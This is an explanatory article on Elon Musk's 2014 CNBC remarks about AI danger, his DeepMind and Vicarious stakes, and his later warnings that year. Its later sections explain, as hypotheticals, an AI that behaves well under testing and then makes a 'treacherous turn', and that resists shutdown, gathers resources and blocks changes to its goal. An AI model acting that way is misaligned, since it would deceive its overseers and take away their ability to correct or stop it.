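# Elon Musk's June 2014 CNBC remarks on DeepMind, Vicarious and the danger of AI

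## What did Musk say on CNBC in June 2014?

On 17 June 2014, Elon Musk, who ran the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told the American business channel CNBC that he had invested in two artificial intelligence (AI) companies, DeepMind and Vicarious. He said he wanted to watch the technology and was not trying to earn a return. He thought AI might have a dangerous outcome and gave the film *The Terminator* as an example.

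Long before the interview, people feared that humans might build machines more capable than themselves and then lose control of them. Researchers call the worst version of this danger an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Musk did not use that term on CNBC. He gave stronger warnings that August and October.

### The programme and the two companies

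CNBC interviewed Musk because SpaceX had just come first in its Disruptor 50, an annual ranking of venture-backed private companies. According to *CNBC Disruptor 50 Surveys the Changing Business Landscape*, a notice from CNBC's parent company, Comcast, the channel chose the fifty from more than 500 nominees and would reveal the full order on 17 June. Julia Boorstin, who led the channel's coverage that week, and Kelly Evans interviewed Musk on *Closing Bell*, which airs as the stock market closes.

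Most of the conversation had nothing to do with AI. According to *Elon Musk Interview* (2014), a blog post of the video, it began with space, turned to Tesla just before the sixth minute and to SolarCity, the solar-power company Musk chaired, at the ninth, and reached AI only at the fifteenth. TheBlaze's *Why Billionaire Elon Musk Is Worried About Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reported that SolarCity planned to buy the panel maker Silevo and that SolarCity's shares closed more than 17.5% up that day. AI came up because Boorstin asked about an investment.

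Musk still had a stake in Vicarious but no longer had one in DeepMind, a London laboratory founded in 2010. DeepMind aimed to design computers that could learn to think like humans, according to Readly's *The control key* (2023), an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. Google had bought DeepMind in January 2014, five months before the interview.

Vicarious, which D. Scott Phoenix and Dileep George founded in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2010, was still independent. Musk and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had joined a $40 million funding round in March 2014. BGR's *Elon Musk*, a report on the interview, quoted the company's website, where Vicarious promised "a unified algorithmic architecture" that would reach "human-level intelligence in vision, language, and motor control". That is close to what people now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full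 range of human intellectual work.

In mid-2014 Vicarious had something far narrower to show, a vision system called the Recursive Cortical Network. The company had announced in October 2013 that the system could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to tell people from programs. It got at least 90% of characters right in a style it had trained on. Luis von Ahn, a pioneer of the CAPTCHA, was unimpressed and pointed to some fifty similar claims since 2003.

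The system's name describes its design. "Cortical" refers to the brain's cortex, from which the engineers borrowed ideas about how sight works. "Recursive" means that the same kind of building block repeats at each level, so that bits of outline combine into parts, and parts into whole letters or objects. The network is also generative, meaning that it contains a model of how such parts produce an image and recognises a picture by finding the combination that best accounts for it. None of this involves recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design, an idea Musk raised later in the year. On air, Musk summed up the approach as "essentially emulating the human brain". That overstated the resemblance, since the program used only some principles borrowed from the brain to read distorted text.

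### The exchange

Boorstin began by saying that Musk made almost no investments outside SpaceX and Tesla. He agreed that he was "not really an investor" and added that the only public shares he owned were in SolarCity and Tesla. She then asked what Vicarious was, since he had just invested in it. Musk mentioned, unprompted, that he had also been an investor in DeepMind "before Google acquired it and Vicarious". Google had bought only DeepMind, though his wording could suggest it had bought both. Its parent company, Alphabet, did not acquire Vicarious until 2022.

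Musk started to give his reason with "Mostly I sort of", then broke off and said "it's not from the standpoint of actually trying to make any investment return". He said he liked to "just keep an eye on what's going on". Weiss (2014), in *Elon Musk*, a report for *Entrepreneur*, left out the false start, which makes the disclaimer read as firmer than it was on air.

Musk then warned, "I think there is potentially a dangerous outcome there and we need to –". Evans interrupted to ask how it was dangerous, and he never said what "we" needed to do. "Potentially, yes," Musk replied, and said there had been movies about this, like *Terminator*. Even if he was right, Evans asked, what dangers did he see that he could actually do something about? Musk answered, "I don't know."

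Boorstin returned to Vicarious and asked Musk why he had invested and what the company did, and he answered with the line about emulating the brain. She then suggested that he wanted to see the technology "used for good and not Terminator-like evil". Musk said yes, but added that the people in the film who created the AI "didn't expect" a *Terminator*-like outcome. He compared this to a line from the British comedy group Monty Python, "Nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition". In the sketch, cardinals in red robes burst into the room whenever somebody complains that they didn't expect an interrogation. "You have to be careful," Musk went on, and he was starting to say what "you want to make sure" of when Evans interrupted again. She found it ironic that a man behind some of the country's most advanced technology should worry about technological advances.

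When one of the hosts asked what AI should be used for, Musk again said "I don't know", then added that there were "some scary outcomes" and that "we should try to make sure the outcomes are good, not bad". Later retellings tended to leave out this uncertainty. Fortune (2017), for instance, put the line about movies directly before the line about scary outcomes, with neither "I don't know" between them.

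Evans then suggested escaping to Mars if there was no other option. "The A.I. will chase us there pretty quickly," Musk said. It was a joke, but it implied that Mars would not protect people from AI, which weakened the case for settling Mars that he had made to the same hosts a few minutes earlier. In the passages that Universe Today collected, he argued for a self-sustaining city there because a species with one planet would last only until "some eventual extinction event, natural or man-made".

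These quotations come from CNBC's published transcript, which Universe Today checked and found "pretty close" to Musk's words but not exact. Where the transcript has "potentially a dangerous outcome", The Verge's report, *Elon Musk is worried that AI research could produce a real-life Terminator*, has "a potential dangerous outcome". Such small differences don't change the meaning. At first, the transcript also spread more widely than the video. Consumerist, in *Elon Musk Cites 'Terminator' As A Reason To "Keep An Eye On" Artificial Intelligence*, took the quotations from Business Insider and guessed that CNBC's own video had left out the part about AI. Universe Today dates the broadcast to 18 June, but this must be a mistake, because Weiss wrote on the 18th that it was "yesterday" and TheBlaze dates it to Tuesday, which was the 17th.

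### What he claimed and what he left open

Apart from the jokes, Musk said that AI could have a bad outcome, and that the people who build it may not intend or foresee that outcome. He also advised being careful and aiming for good outcomes, which hardly anyone would dispute.

Musk did not explain how a program that reads distorted letters, or any successor to it, would come to threaten anyone. His only indication of probability was the word "potentially", which commits him to very little. He did not say whether he meant AI like the systems of 2014 or a machine far cleverer than people. He also offered no remedy, although he was interrupted both times he seemed about to propose something.

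Musk also gave no date for AI, though he gave dates freely on every other subject. He hoped to see the first people on Mars in 10 to 12 years, a mass-market electric car in about three, and a recovered rocket booster flying again the next year. He said nothing about AI that could later be checked. This may be because he knew much less about AI than about rockets and cars, or because the hosts didn't ask him for a date. They asked how AI was dangerous, what could be done about it and what it was for.

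### The quarrel over *The Terminator*

The comparison to *The Terminator* annoyed some people who shared Musk's worry. The interview came up that week on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk was a long-standing subject, and several commenters thought the film was the wrong place to start. One commenter's rule of thumb was that anyone who mentions Skynet is probably not worth listening to. Skynet is the military computer network in the films that turns on humanity and sends killer robots after the survivors.

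Another commenter gave the objection in full. He said the film encourages people to imagine AI as an evil genius that wants to rule or exterminate, though a machine would have such wishes only if its makers had somehow put them there. In his view, intelligent listeners spot the mistake, conclude that the fear of AI rests on nothing better, and stop paying attention. He had done the same himself, and until about six months earlier had thought that anyone afraid of AI was a crank, because every argument he had heard was of this type. The paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003, changed his mind. In it, a very powerful AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible uses up everything within reach, including the atoms in human bodies, without needing to hate anyone.

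The defence closest to Musk's words was that he meant unexpected dangers in general, not any particular one. The transcript supports this. Boorstin had just offered him the word "evil", and he answered by talking about builders who "didn't expect" what they got, then made a joke about surprise. If he had feared wicked robots, he would have had no reason to change the subject. His critics on the forum rightly replied that "AI may have unexpected dangers" is too vague to show how far he had thought the matter through. His parting joke also weakens the defence, because an AI that chases people to Mars sounds much more like the robot in the film than like a paperclip factory.

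Other commenters defended the film itself. Its characters build Skynet to run strategic defence, then panic and try to shut it down when it becomes far more capable than they had planned. Skynet strikes back because it now counts all people as a threat, but it never gloats or does harm for its own sake. On this reading, the plot fairly illustrates a standard argument that an AI system, whatever its goal, will usually do better if it stays switched on and has plenty of resources, so it may resist shutdown and take what it needs without any malice. The argument is a good one, but Musk did not make it on CNBC. He mentioned only the title and one fact about the plot, so a viewer who remembered the action better than the backstory would have heard a warning about evil robots, as Boorstin, sitting opposite him, evidently did.

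A final group did not mind the inaccuracy. They argued that people often come to an unfamiliar idea through a familiar, slightly wrong one, and that nearly everyone had seen *The Terminator*.

### First reactions, and earlier statements

The headlines went further than Musk did in the interview. *Entrepreneur*'s headline had him saying he was afraid of a "'Terminator'-Like Catastrophe", and Weiss wrote of his "paranoia" in the article. BGR's headline had him agreeing that we should fear *Terminator*-style AI. The transcript contains neither statement. Consumerist treated the story as a joke and recommended underground bunkers. The Verge's writer thought that Musk was clearly not entirely serious but that his call for caution seemed genuine, which is probably the fairest of the early readings.

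The blogger who had timed the video wrote that Musk's caution "totally baffles" the hosts, and the blog's readers liked him for it. One reader suspected that the question had caught Musk off guard in front of a cheerleading business audience. The reader recommended a fuller treatment in a 2000 *Wired* essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, about technologies that might leave no place for people.

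The worry had also appeared in the press a few weeks earlier. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three fellow scientists argued in *The Independent* that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* recalled in October that Hawking's essay had "made waves" in the spring and started arguments about robots enslaving people. A business journalist in mid-June could well have come across it. On CNBC, Musk added a famous name to an existing public argument, but he gave much less of the reasoning than Hawking's group had.

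Musk's CNBC remarks were one of his first public statements about the danger of AI, as accounts often say, but not the first. Emerj, a site about AI in business, compiled a dated catalogue of everything it could find him saying on the subject. The earliest entry is a video that *Inc.* magazine released on 12 April 2014, in which Musk talks with Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist from the firm DFJ. A little over four minutes in, they discuss AI and joke about *The Terminator*, and Jurvetson mentions that SpaceX's data centre has "Cyberdyne Systems" in it. Cyberdyne is the fictional company that creates Skynet, and one of Jurvetson's photographs confirms that SpaceX used the name. *The Terminator* had therefore been a running joke at SpaceX for at least two months before Musk mentioned it on CNBC, where the reference seemed improvised under pressure.

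Emerj asked its readers to send in anything earlier, and its catalogue, last updated in April 2017, still began with the April video. In a talk at Stanford in October 2015, Musk recalled picking out AI in college as one of the things that would most affect humanity, but he was speaking from memory, and more about AI's importance than its danger. He had discussed the danger privately with DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in 2012. He was also in touch with academics who studied it. In late October 2014, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge wrote in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* that he had joined its advisory board "several months ago", which could mean before or after the CNBC interview.

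Emerj's compiler thought that the April conversation contained some of the same ideas as the later warnings, but with less seriousness, and that the June remarks did not attract much attention either. Judging by the catalogue, the CNBC interview was the first time Musk had publicly given the danger of AI as a reason for an investment.

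## Why did he invest, and could a shareholder keep watch?

Musk met Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, in 2012 at a conference organised by Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm. Thiel was Musk's old business partner from PayPal, and the fund had invested in both SpaceX and DeepMind. Hassabis got a tour of the SpaceX factory, and afterwards the two men ate in its canteen.

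### The conversation and the $5 million

*Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) reports that Musk told Hassabis over lunch that he wanted to reach Mars so that human consciousness might survive a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, because machines could become superintelligent, meaning far beyond the best human minds in almost every field, and might decide to get rid of people. Musk said nothing for almost a minute. He concluded that Hassabis could be right and invested $5 million in DeepMind as a way to monitor it.

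Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report a sharper version of Hassabis's reply in *Ego, fear and money*, a *New York Times* investigation. Hassabis said the Mars plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow the colonists and destroy humanity there too. So when Musk joked on CNBC that AI would chase people to Mars, he was repeating an argument he had heard two years earlier from Hassabis, who was trying to build such machines.

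Both accounts of his motive match what he said on CNBC, but neither is really independent of him. Isaacson wrote his biography of Musk with his cooperation, and only Musk could say for certain why he invested.

The sum of $5 million has better support. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* reported 505,051 shares in the name of the Elon Musk Revocable Trust, based on a list of shareholders at Companies House, the British company register. At $9.90 a share, $5,000,000 would buy 505,050.5 shares, which rounds up to exactly that number. The price is an inference, but the match is too close to put down to chance.

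Isaacson's statement that Musk invested "promptly" is harder to reconcile with the register. The filing history in Companies House's *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* shows no issue of new shares between 12 March 2012 and 28 March 2013. Musk may have met Hassabis very early in 2012, or bought his shares from an existing holder. Otherwise, he got them in the spring of 2013 at the earliest and owned them for ten months or less before Google bought the company.

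Musk's stake in DeepMind was already public by the time of the interview. In January 2014, City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* listed a trust led by Musk among the company's small investors. On CNBC, he added his reason for investing.

### The Vicarious round

Vicarious raised its $40 million in March 2014, two months after Musk lost his stake in DeepMind. The timing is consistent with Musk wanting another company to watch, though he never said on air that this was why he invested.

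Formation 8, a venture capital firm, led the round. The Register's *Zuckerberg, Musk and Fake Steve Jobs invest in secretive AI firm* (2014) named Musk, Zuckerberg and Ashton Kutcher as investors. Kutcher, an actor who had played the Apple founder Steve Jobs, invested through his own fund. Vicarious's co-founder Scott Phoenix would not tell a reporter for Entrepreneur's *The Robots Are Coming* whether Musk had taken part, but Musk confirmed on CNBC that he had. In April, TechCrunch reported, four more wealthy founders and executives added money to the round: Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Jerry Yang of Yahoo, Janus Friis of Skype and Marc Benioff of Salesforce. Phoenix would not say how much they added. Musk's share of the $40 million seems never to have become public, so outsiders cannot work out what he stood to gain.

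Phoenix warned that the company would not make a profit any time soon, which fits Musk's claim that he wasn't after a return but doesn't prove it. Phoenix also hoped that Vicarious's computers would one day do most of the jobs people do, so an investor who believed him could expect to become very rich after a long wait.

Vicarious also said little about how its technology worked and did not disclose its exact address, for fear of spies and hackers. Buying shares was one of the few ways an outsider could get a closer look.

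Both investments also have a more ordinary explanation. Founders Fund had backed both DeepMind and Vicarious, so Musk was putting money into companies his friends had already invested in. That doesn't contradict the motive he gave, but it suggests that he watched the companies his circle brought him and had not searched the field for the most dangerous ones.

### Did he make money?

Musk almost certainly made a return on DeepMind. Pulse puts the company's total at 16,406,358 shares when Google bought it, so his 505,051 shares were about 3.1% of the company. If every share fetched the same price, he received that fraction of what Google paid.

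Google did not publish the price, and reports of it vary. Entrepreneur reported $400 million and Pulse $600 million, while Metz and colleagues say that Google offered $650 million. *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023) gives $500 million. Some of the variation may come from confusion between pounds and dollars, because City A.M. reported £400 million, which was worth about $660 million at the time.

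| Reported sale price | Musk's 3.08% | Gain over $5 million | Multiple of his money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $12.3 million | $7.3 million | 2.5 |
| $500 million | $15.4 million | $10.4 million | 3.1 |
| $600 million | $18.5 million | $13.5 million | 3.7 |
| $650 million | $20.0 million | $15.0 million | 4.0 |

These figures are approximate and before tax. Any options that staff held would have reduced Musk's cut. Special rights attached to his shares could have raised it, and DeepMind changed the rights on some of its shares in December 2013. But even at the lowest of these totals, he would have lost money only if his shares had fetched less than half the average price. Metz and colleagues also write that he made a profit.

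Musk's profit on DeepMind doesn't show that he invested to make one. The test of the motive he gave CNBC is what he did when the profit was on offer, and he tried to stop the sale. An investor who wanted a quick return would have been delighted to at least double his money.

That evidence is limited, because Musk might have expected the shares to be worth far more later, or wanted a larger say in the company. Still, $5 million was a small sum for a man already worth billions, and Metz and colleagues report that by investing he broke an informal rule against backing companies he didn't run. His disclaimer is believable for DeepMind, but for Vicarious there is little evidence besides his word.

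### What a 3% shareholder could see and block

British company law gives a small shareholder in a private company few ways to monitor it. He receives the annual accounts and notice of shareholders' meetings, where he can vote. He has no general right to read the board's papers, enter the laboratory or see its experiments. DeepMind's public accounts for 2012 were in the reduced form that small companies may file. Musk could have learned from any accounts what the company spent, but almost nothing about what its programs could do.

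Investors often negotiate for more, such as regular reports or a seat on the board. Musk's terms are not public, but Companies House has no record of him as a director. The directors did include Luke Nosek of Founders Fund and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had made his fortune from the internet-calling service Skype. Tallinn's fund ended up with only about 1% of the company, a third of Musk's holding, but as a director he could learn much more about the company than Musk could.

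Hassabis would talk to Musk, which is access the law doesn't guarantee a shareholder. In 2017 Musk told *Vanity Fair* that the stake "gave me more visibility into the rate at which things were improving". He thought the rate was accelerating and "far faster than people realize", according to AI Business' *Elon Musk Invested in DeepMind to Keep an Eye on AI's Progress* (2017). This is the best evidence that the shares served the purpose he described on CNBC, though it is his own recollection, three years after he lost them, and he didn't say what he had seen. His account is plausible because DeepMind had built a system that learned to play Atari games such as *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, and somebody close to the company could have watched it improve long before most people had heard of it.

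Musk seems to have learned very little about the efforts to buy DeepMind, even though he was a shareholder keeping an eye on the company. Metz and colleagues, citing three people familiar with the matter, report that Google and Facebook were both trying to acquire it by the end of 2012. In Isaacson's account, Musk heard of Google's plan only at the end of 2013. If both dates are right, Google had been trying to buy DeepMind for about a year before he found out.

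Musk may even have helped bring in the buyer, Google. Isaacson writes that a few weeks after the talk in the canteen, Musk described DeepMind to Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive at the time, whose house he often stayed at. Page later saw the Atari system at work and wanted to buy the company. He would probably have found DeepMind without Musk, since Facebook did, but it's impossible to know.

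A 3.1% stake was too small to block anything. Shareholders in a British company need 5% of the votes to force a meeting and more than 25% to veto a change to its constitution. Founders Fund, with 27.4%, had that veto. The three founders together held 30.7%, and a DeepMind spokesperson told Pulse's reporter that they always had a majority on the board. From June 2013 they held only three of the six seats, so the majority must have depended on extra votes or an ally. Either way, anyone who wanted to stop a sale had to persuade Hassabis.

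### The attempt to stop the Google sale

Musk and Nosek tried to persuade Hassabis not to sell DeepMind to Google. They began raising money for an alternative offer, and during a party in Los Angeles they shut themselves in an upstairs closet and talked to him over Skype for an hour. According to Isaacson, Musk argued that Page must not control the future of AI. The effort failed, and Google announced the purchase in January 2014.

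Hassabis had reasons to sell that a few rich friends could not easily answer. He had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought that was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Then, in late 2012, Google paid $44 million to hire Geoffrey Hinton, a Toronto professor who had made a breakthrough in image recognition, and two of his students. A small laboratory could not keep its researchers at such prices, and Hassabis decided that he had to sell. Metz and colleagues report that he and his co-founders required the buyer not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and to let an independent board oversee any artificial general intelligence. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these conditions. Hassabis was also thinking about safety, and he judged that a contract with Google would protect it better than independence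 on borrowed money.

Nosek's position was awkward too. Pulse estimates that, at a price of $600 million, his firm's shares brought in about $164 million. A venture fund has to answer to its investors. Isaacson attributes the attempt to Nosek and Musk, and doesn't say that Founders Fund was behind it.

Musk mentioned none of this on CNBC five months later. When he told Kelly Evans that he didn't know what he could do about the dangers, he had recently tried to do something and failed. He may well have bought the shares to "keep an eye on" AI, but by June 2014 that explanation was incomplete, because he had learned that watching was not enough for him.

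The sale left Musk one possible means of oversight. According to Isaacson, Page agreed to a "safety council" with Musk as a member, while Metz and colleagues trace the council to conditions that DeepMind's founders had set. It first met on 14 August 2015, nearly nineteen months after the sale, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended. Isaacson writes that the council never met again and that Musk thought it worthless. At the time of the CNBC interview, the council had not yet met, and Vicarious was the only one of the two companies Musk could still watch as an owner.

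### When did Musk and Page quarrel?

Musk objected to Google largely because of Page, and accounts differ on when the two fell out. Isaacson places it at Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley in 2013. Musk argued that without safeguards AI might replace humans or make them extinct. Page asked why that would matter if the machines were conscious too, since it would be the next stage of evolution, and accused Musk of favouring his own species. Metz and colleagues tell much the same story but set it at Musk's 44th birthday party, in Napa in July 2015. Rivlin (2025), in a book on the AI industry, also dates a bitter argument between the two men to the summer of 2015.

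The date of the quarrel matters because it can explain only what came after it. If Page told Musk in the summer of 2013 that the end of humanity might be no great loss, Musk had a powerful reason to fight DeepMind's sale to Page's company that winter, and he already knew Page's view when he went on CNBC in June 2014. If the quarrel took place in 2015, it can't explain either the interview or his attempt to stop the sale. It would explain why the safety council went so badly, since the two men would have met there about a month after the quarrel, and why Musk helped found a rival laboratory, OpenAI, that December.

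The later date is better supported. The reporters spoke to two people who were at the party, and they describe the evening in detail. Page was also still praising Musk in public in 2014. Thier recalls him saying that year that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity. The two could still have quarrelled the year before, but Page's praise makes a serious breach less likely.

Musk's testimony doesn't settle the date. In court in April 2026, he traced OpenAI's existence to Page's insult, Fortune (2026) reported. He also testified that Page stopped speaking to him after Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever, a leading Google researcher, to OpenAI, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. Metz and colleagues say the silence began soon after the party.

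Musk and Page quite possibly argued more than once. Isaacson writes that Musk raised the dangers of AI almost obsessively in their late-night conversations, and that these began after he told Page about DeepMind. So Musk could have known by the end of 2013 that Page was unworried, whichever party the famous row happened at. That alone would explain the attempt to block the sale.

### Tallinn's verdict, and the case against such investments

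Jaan Tallinn tried the same thing more systematically, putting more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups in the hope of steering AI towards safety. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). The theory is that a company sells only so many shares and board seats, so worried investors who take them leave fewer for indifferent ones.

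By 2023 he thought it had failed. He said the laboratories he had funded were privately concerned about the danger but avoided public steps to address it. He was disappointed that they had not signed an open letter, which Musk signed, calling for a six-month pause in AI research. He had come to favour a government limit on the computing power companies may use to train new models.

Tallinn was judging an attempt to steer a company, which is more than Musk claimed on CNBC. An investor who fails to change a company's course can still learn a good deal about where it is going. But Tallinn's experience at DeepMind is still discouraging. He had the board seat that Musk lacked, and he and every other director lost their seats when Google took over on 24 January 2014. The displacement theory works only while the careful investors are still there, and a buyer with enough money can remove them all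 at once.

A more serious objection is that such investment increases the danger it is meant to guard against. A laboratory spends an investor's money on researchers and computers, whatever his reasons for providing it. Tallinn had the same worry about Anthropic, an AI company whose founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it too careless about safety. He led its first large funding round, of $124 million. He thought it was great to have a safety-focused laboratory, but he also called it "proliferation", because another competitor might make the others hurry.

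The usual reply is that somebody else would have invested. This is convincing for Vicarious, because Bezos and three other tycoons added money within weeks of the main round, so the company would hardly have been short of money without Musk. It is weaker for DeepMind, since few people were interested in AI when the company began in 2010 and early money is the hardest to replace. But Google and Facebook were probably already interested by the time Musk's money arrived. His $5 million was also tiny compared with DeepMind's later losses. Pulse reports that the company lost £54.3 million in 2015, under Google, and Musk's whole investment would have covered less than a month of that.

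But this reply creates a problem for an investor who relies on it. If a company can easily replace his money, he hasn't sped it up much, but he also can't threaten to withdraw the money, and the company has little reason to listen to him. Musk's stake in DeepMind fits this description. It probably did little harm and may have taught him something about the pace of research, but it gave him no power the one time he wanted some.

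### What became of Vicarious

Vicarious never produced the human-like intelligence it had promised on its website. In 2017 it raised another $50 million in a round led by Khosla Ventures, and by then it was working on software to help robots learn a variety of tasks. Musk had said on CNBC that the company was more or less trying to emulate the brain, but Phoenix told VentureBeat (2017) that "we aren't trying to emulate the brain exactly", and compared the work to building an aeroplane, which borrows a light body and movable wings from birds but not the colour of their feathers.

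Intrinsic, a robotics software company within Google's parent, Alphabet, bought Vicarious in 2022, according to Vicarious's website. The price was undisclosed, and it is unclear whether Musk still held his shares. Alphabet now owned both companies he had invested in to keep an eye on AI.

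## How did his warnings change by the end of 2014?

Less than seven weeks after the CNBC interview, Musk recommended a book containing the argument he had not made on air. By the end of November, he had described how AI might do harm, suggested government oversight, and given a date in a message he had not meant to publish.

### The August tweets

Musk posted two tweets about AI on August 2 or 3; sources differ on the date, probably because of time zones. One recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press had published the month before, and continued: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In the other, Musk wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence," and added that this was "increasingly probable". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014)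 reproduced both tweets.

Musk feared that humanity might be the boot loader for superintelligence. A boot loader is a small program that runs when a computer starts up, loads the operating system, hands over control and then has nothing more to do. According to accounts of his quarrel with Musk, Larry Page described much the same prospect and did not mind it.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is about how much harm AI could do, not how likely the harm is. Musk addressed likelihood only with the phrase "increasingly probable", which means the probability was rising but doesn't specify how high it was. The phrase would fit a rise from 1% to 2% as well as one from 40% to 60%.

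He gave no reasons in either tweet, but he told people where to find some. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* noted that he also recommended *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat's 2013 book on how AI could threaten human existence. Emerj's compiler judged that the tweets drew little attention at first.

### The machine that ends spam

Musk first explained the danger in public at *Vanity Fair*'s New Establishment Summit in San Francisco, where his future biographer, Walter Isaacson, interviewed him. At the time, Isaacson ran the Aspen Institute, a think tank that co-hosted the event. IBTimes' *Artificial Intelligence Could Delete Humans Like Spam Email* puts Musk on stage on Wednesday, 8 October. Aspen Institute's *Vanity Fair's New Establishment Summit* (2014) gives the event's dates as 8 and 9 October, so Emerj's date of 6 October for the conversation must be wrong.

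Musk said that AI was advancing "much faster than almost anyone realises, even within Silicon Valley", according to Shortlist's *Real life Tony Stark fears AI could 'delete' humans*. When Isaacson asked why that was dangerous, Musk said he was worried about a machine capable of "recursive self-improvement", or repeatedly improving its own design, especially if its "utility function" was harmful to humanity (Geier, 2014, *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*). A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes, and an AI system tries to get the highest score it can.

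His example was a machine meant to get rid of spam email, which might conclude that "the best way of getting rid of spam is getting rid of humans". The audience laughed. Isaacson asked whether he read too much science fiction, and Musk said he probably did. He also told the audience there was a "one in a billion chance that this is reality", as opposed to a simulation, which probably made the spam example harder to take seriously. In June he had joked that AI would chase people to Mars, but now he said in earnest that it was "more likely than not" that a catastrophe on Earth would follow them there.

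Reporters misreported the example. Business Insider's *Killer Robots Will Be Here Within Five Years* and the IBTimes headline both had robots deleting humans "like spam". In Musk's version, the machine is trying to reduce spam and targets people because they send it, not because it mistakes them for junk. Musk was talking about a superintelligence. Geier suggested that the threat might grow out of the program that already sorts your email, but an ordinary filter cannot make plans about people.

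### How ending spam could mean ending people

The argument comes from Bostrom, who had published the paperclip version in 2003 and developed it at length in *Superintelligence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI safe, published a good short statement of it that autumn, *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014).

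Bostrom starts from his orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals are separate matters. A machine could be brilliant at reaching goals and still have a trivial one. If its makers gave it a utility function that subtracts one point for every spam message anyone sends or receives, the best possible score would be zero. Human life, freedom and the usefulness of email do not appear in that function, so the machine would sacrifice any amount of them to prevent one more spam message.

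Suppose there would be 100 spam messages without the machine, and it can choose between two plans. It can run a very good filter that misses two messages, for a score of −2, or it can try to get rid of everybody. The second plan scores 0 if it works. If it fails, people switch the machine off and all the spam comes back, for a score of −100.

An early version of the machine might have a 1% chance of succeeding against humanity. Its expected score from trying is then −99, far worse than the −2 from running the filter, so it runs the filter and its makers are delighted. Then it improves itself until its chance of success is 99%. The expected score from trying is now −1, so it chooses the harmful plan, even though its goal is the same as before. With these numbers, it switches when its chance of success passes 98%.

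This is why Musk mentioned self-improvement and the utility function together. A badly chosen goal does little harm in a weak machine, and a powerful machine with a well-chosen goal might do a lot of good. Good behaviour in testing would prove little, since the same bad goal can lead a machine to behave well while it is weak and badly once it is strong. Bostrom calls such a change of behaviour a "treacherous turn".

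MIRI makes the same argument using a machine that calculates digits of pi, a goal that has even less to do with people than spam does. The machine would still have reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown, as defenders of *The Terminator* said Skynet did. It would also have reasons to become cleverer and to stop anyone from changing its goal. Bostrom calls such aims "convergent instrumental goals". They are instrumental because they are only a means to the machine's final goal, and convergent because almost any final goal leads to them.

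Bostrom accepts that a machine clever enough to defeat humanity might understand that its makers never meant this. But it would still act on the score they gave it, which does not reward understanding what they meant. He argues that even with a modest target, such as fewer than ten spam messages a year, the machine could never be completely certain it had met the target, so it might go on gathering resources to make sure.

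Musk supported only one part of this argument, using the spam example to show how a goal that sounds harmless could turn out to be harmful. He raised self-improvement as a hypothetical, and gave no reason to think that such a machine could be built or that its abilities would grow faster than people's ability to control it. He also did not explain why its makers would fail to notice the flaw in its goal. Bostrom's book deals with all of these questions.

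### "Summoning the demon"

On 24 October, Musk spoke at the centenary celebration of the aeronautics and astronautics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Jaime Peraire, the head of the department, interviewed him on stage, mostly about rockets, Mars and cars. AI came up after more than an hour, when someone in the audience asked whether Musk planned to enter the field and whether it was anywhere near ready.

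Musk replied that, if he had to guess, "our biggest existential threat" was "probably" AI. He was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", perhaps both national and international, so that "we don't do something very foolish". He then said that "with artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon". In such stories, he said, a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, but it "doesn't work out". Somebody asked whether this meant there would be no HAL 9000, the murderous computer from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, on the way to Mars. Musk said HAL would be "like a puppy dog" next to what he had in mind. The Daily Dot has the fullest transcript of these remarks.

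The subject seems to have absorbed Musk. Kramer (2014), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Humanity's 'Biggest Existential Threat'* for Live Science, reported that he was still thinking about it so deeply that the next questioner had to repeat herself. He never answered the question about his own plans. In December 2015 he helped found OpenAI.

The demon became the most famous thing he said about AI that year. In one way it was a step back from the spam machine, because a demon is malicious and the image revived the idea of evil AI that had annoyed readers on LessWrong in June. But his story was mostly about the man, who comes to harm because he trusts his safety measures, the pentagram and holy water. In June, Musk had talked about builders who "didn't expect" a disaster. At MIT he talked about builders who know of the danger and think they have it under control, which is a more serious charge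 against the companies doing the work. It is unclear where the image came from. Emerj's compiler wondered whether the source was *Daemon*, a Daniel Suarez novel mentioned beneath Musk's August tweet.

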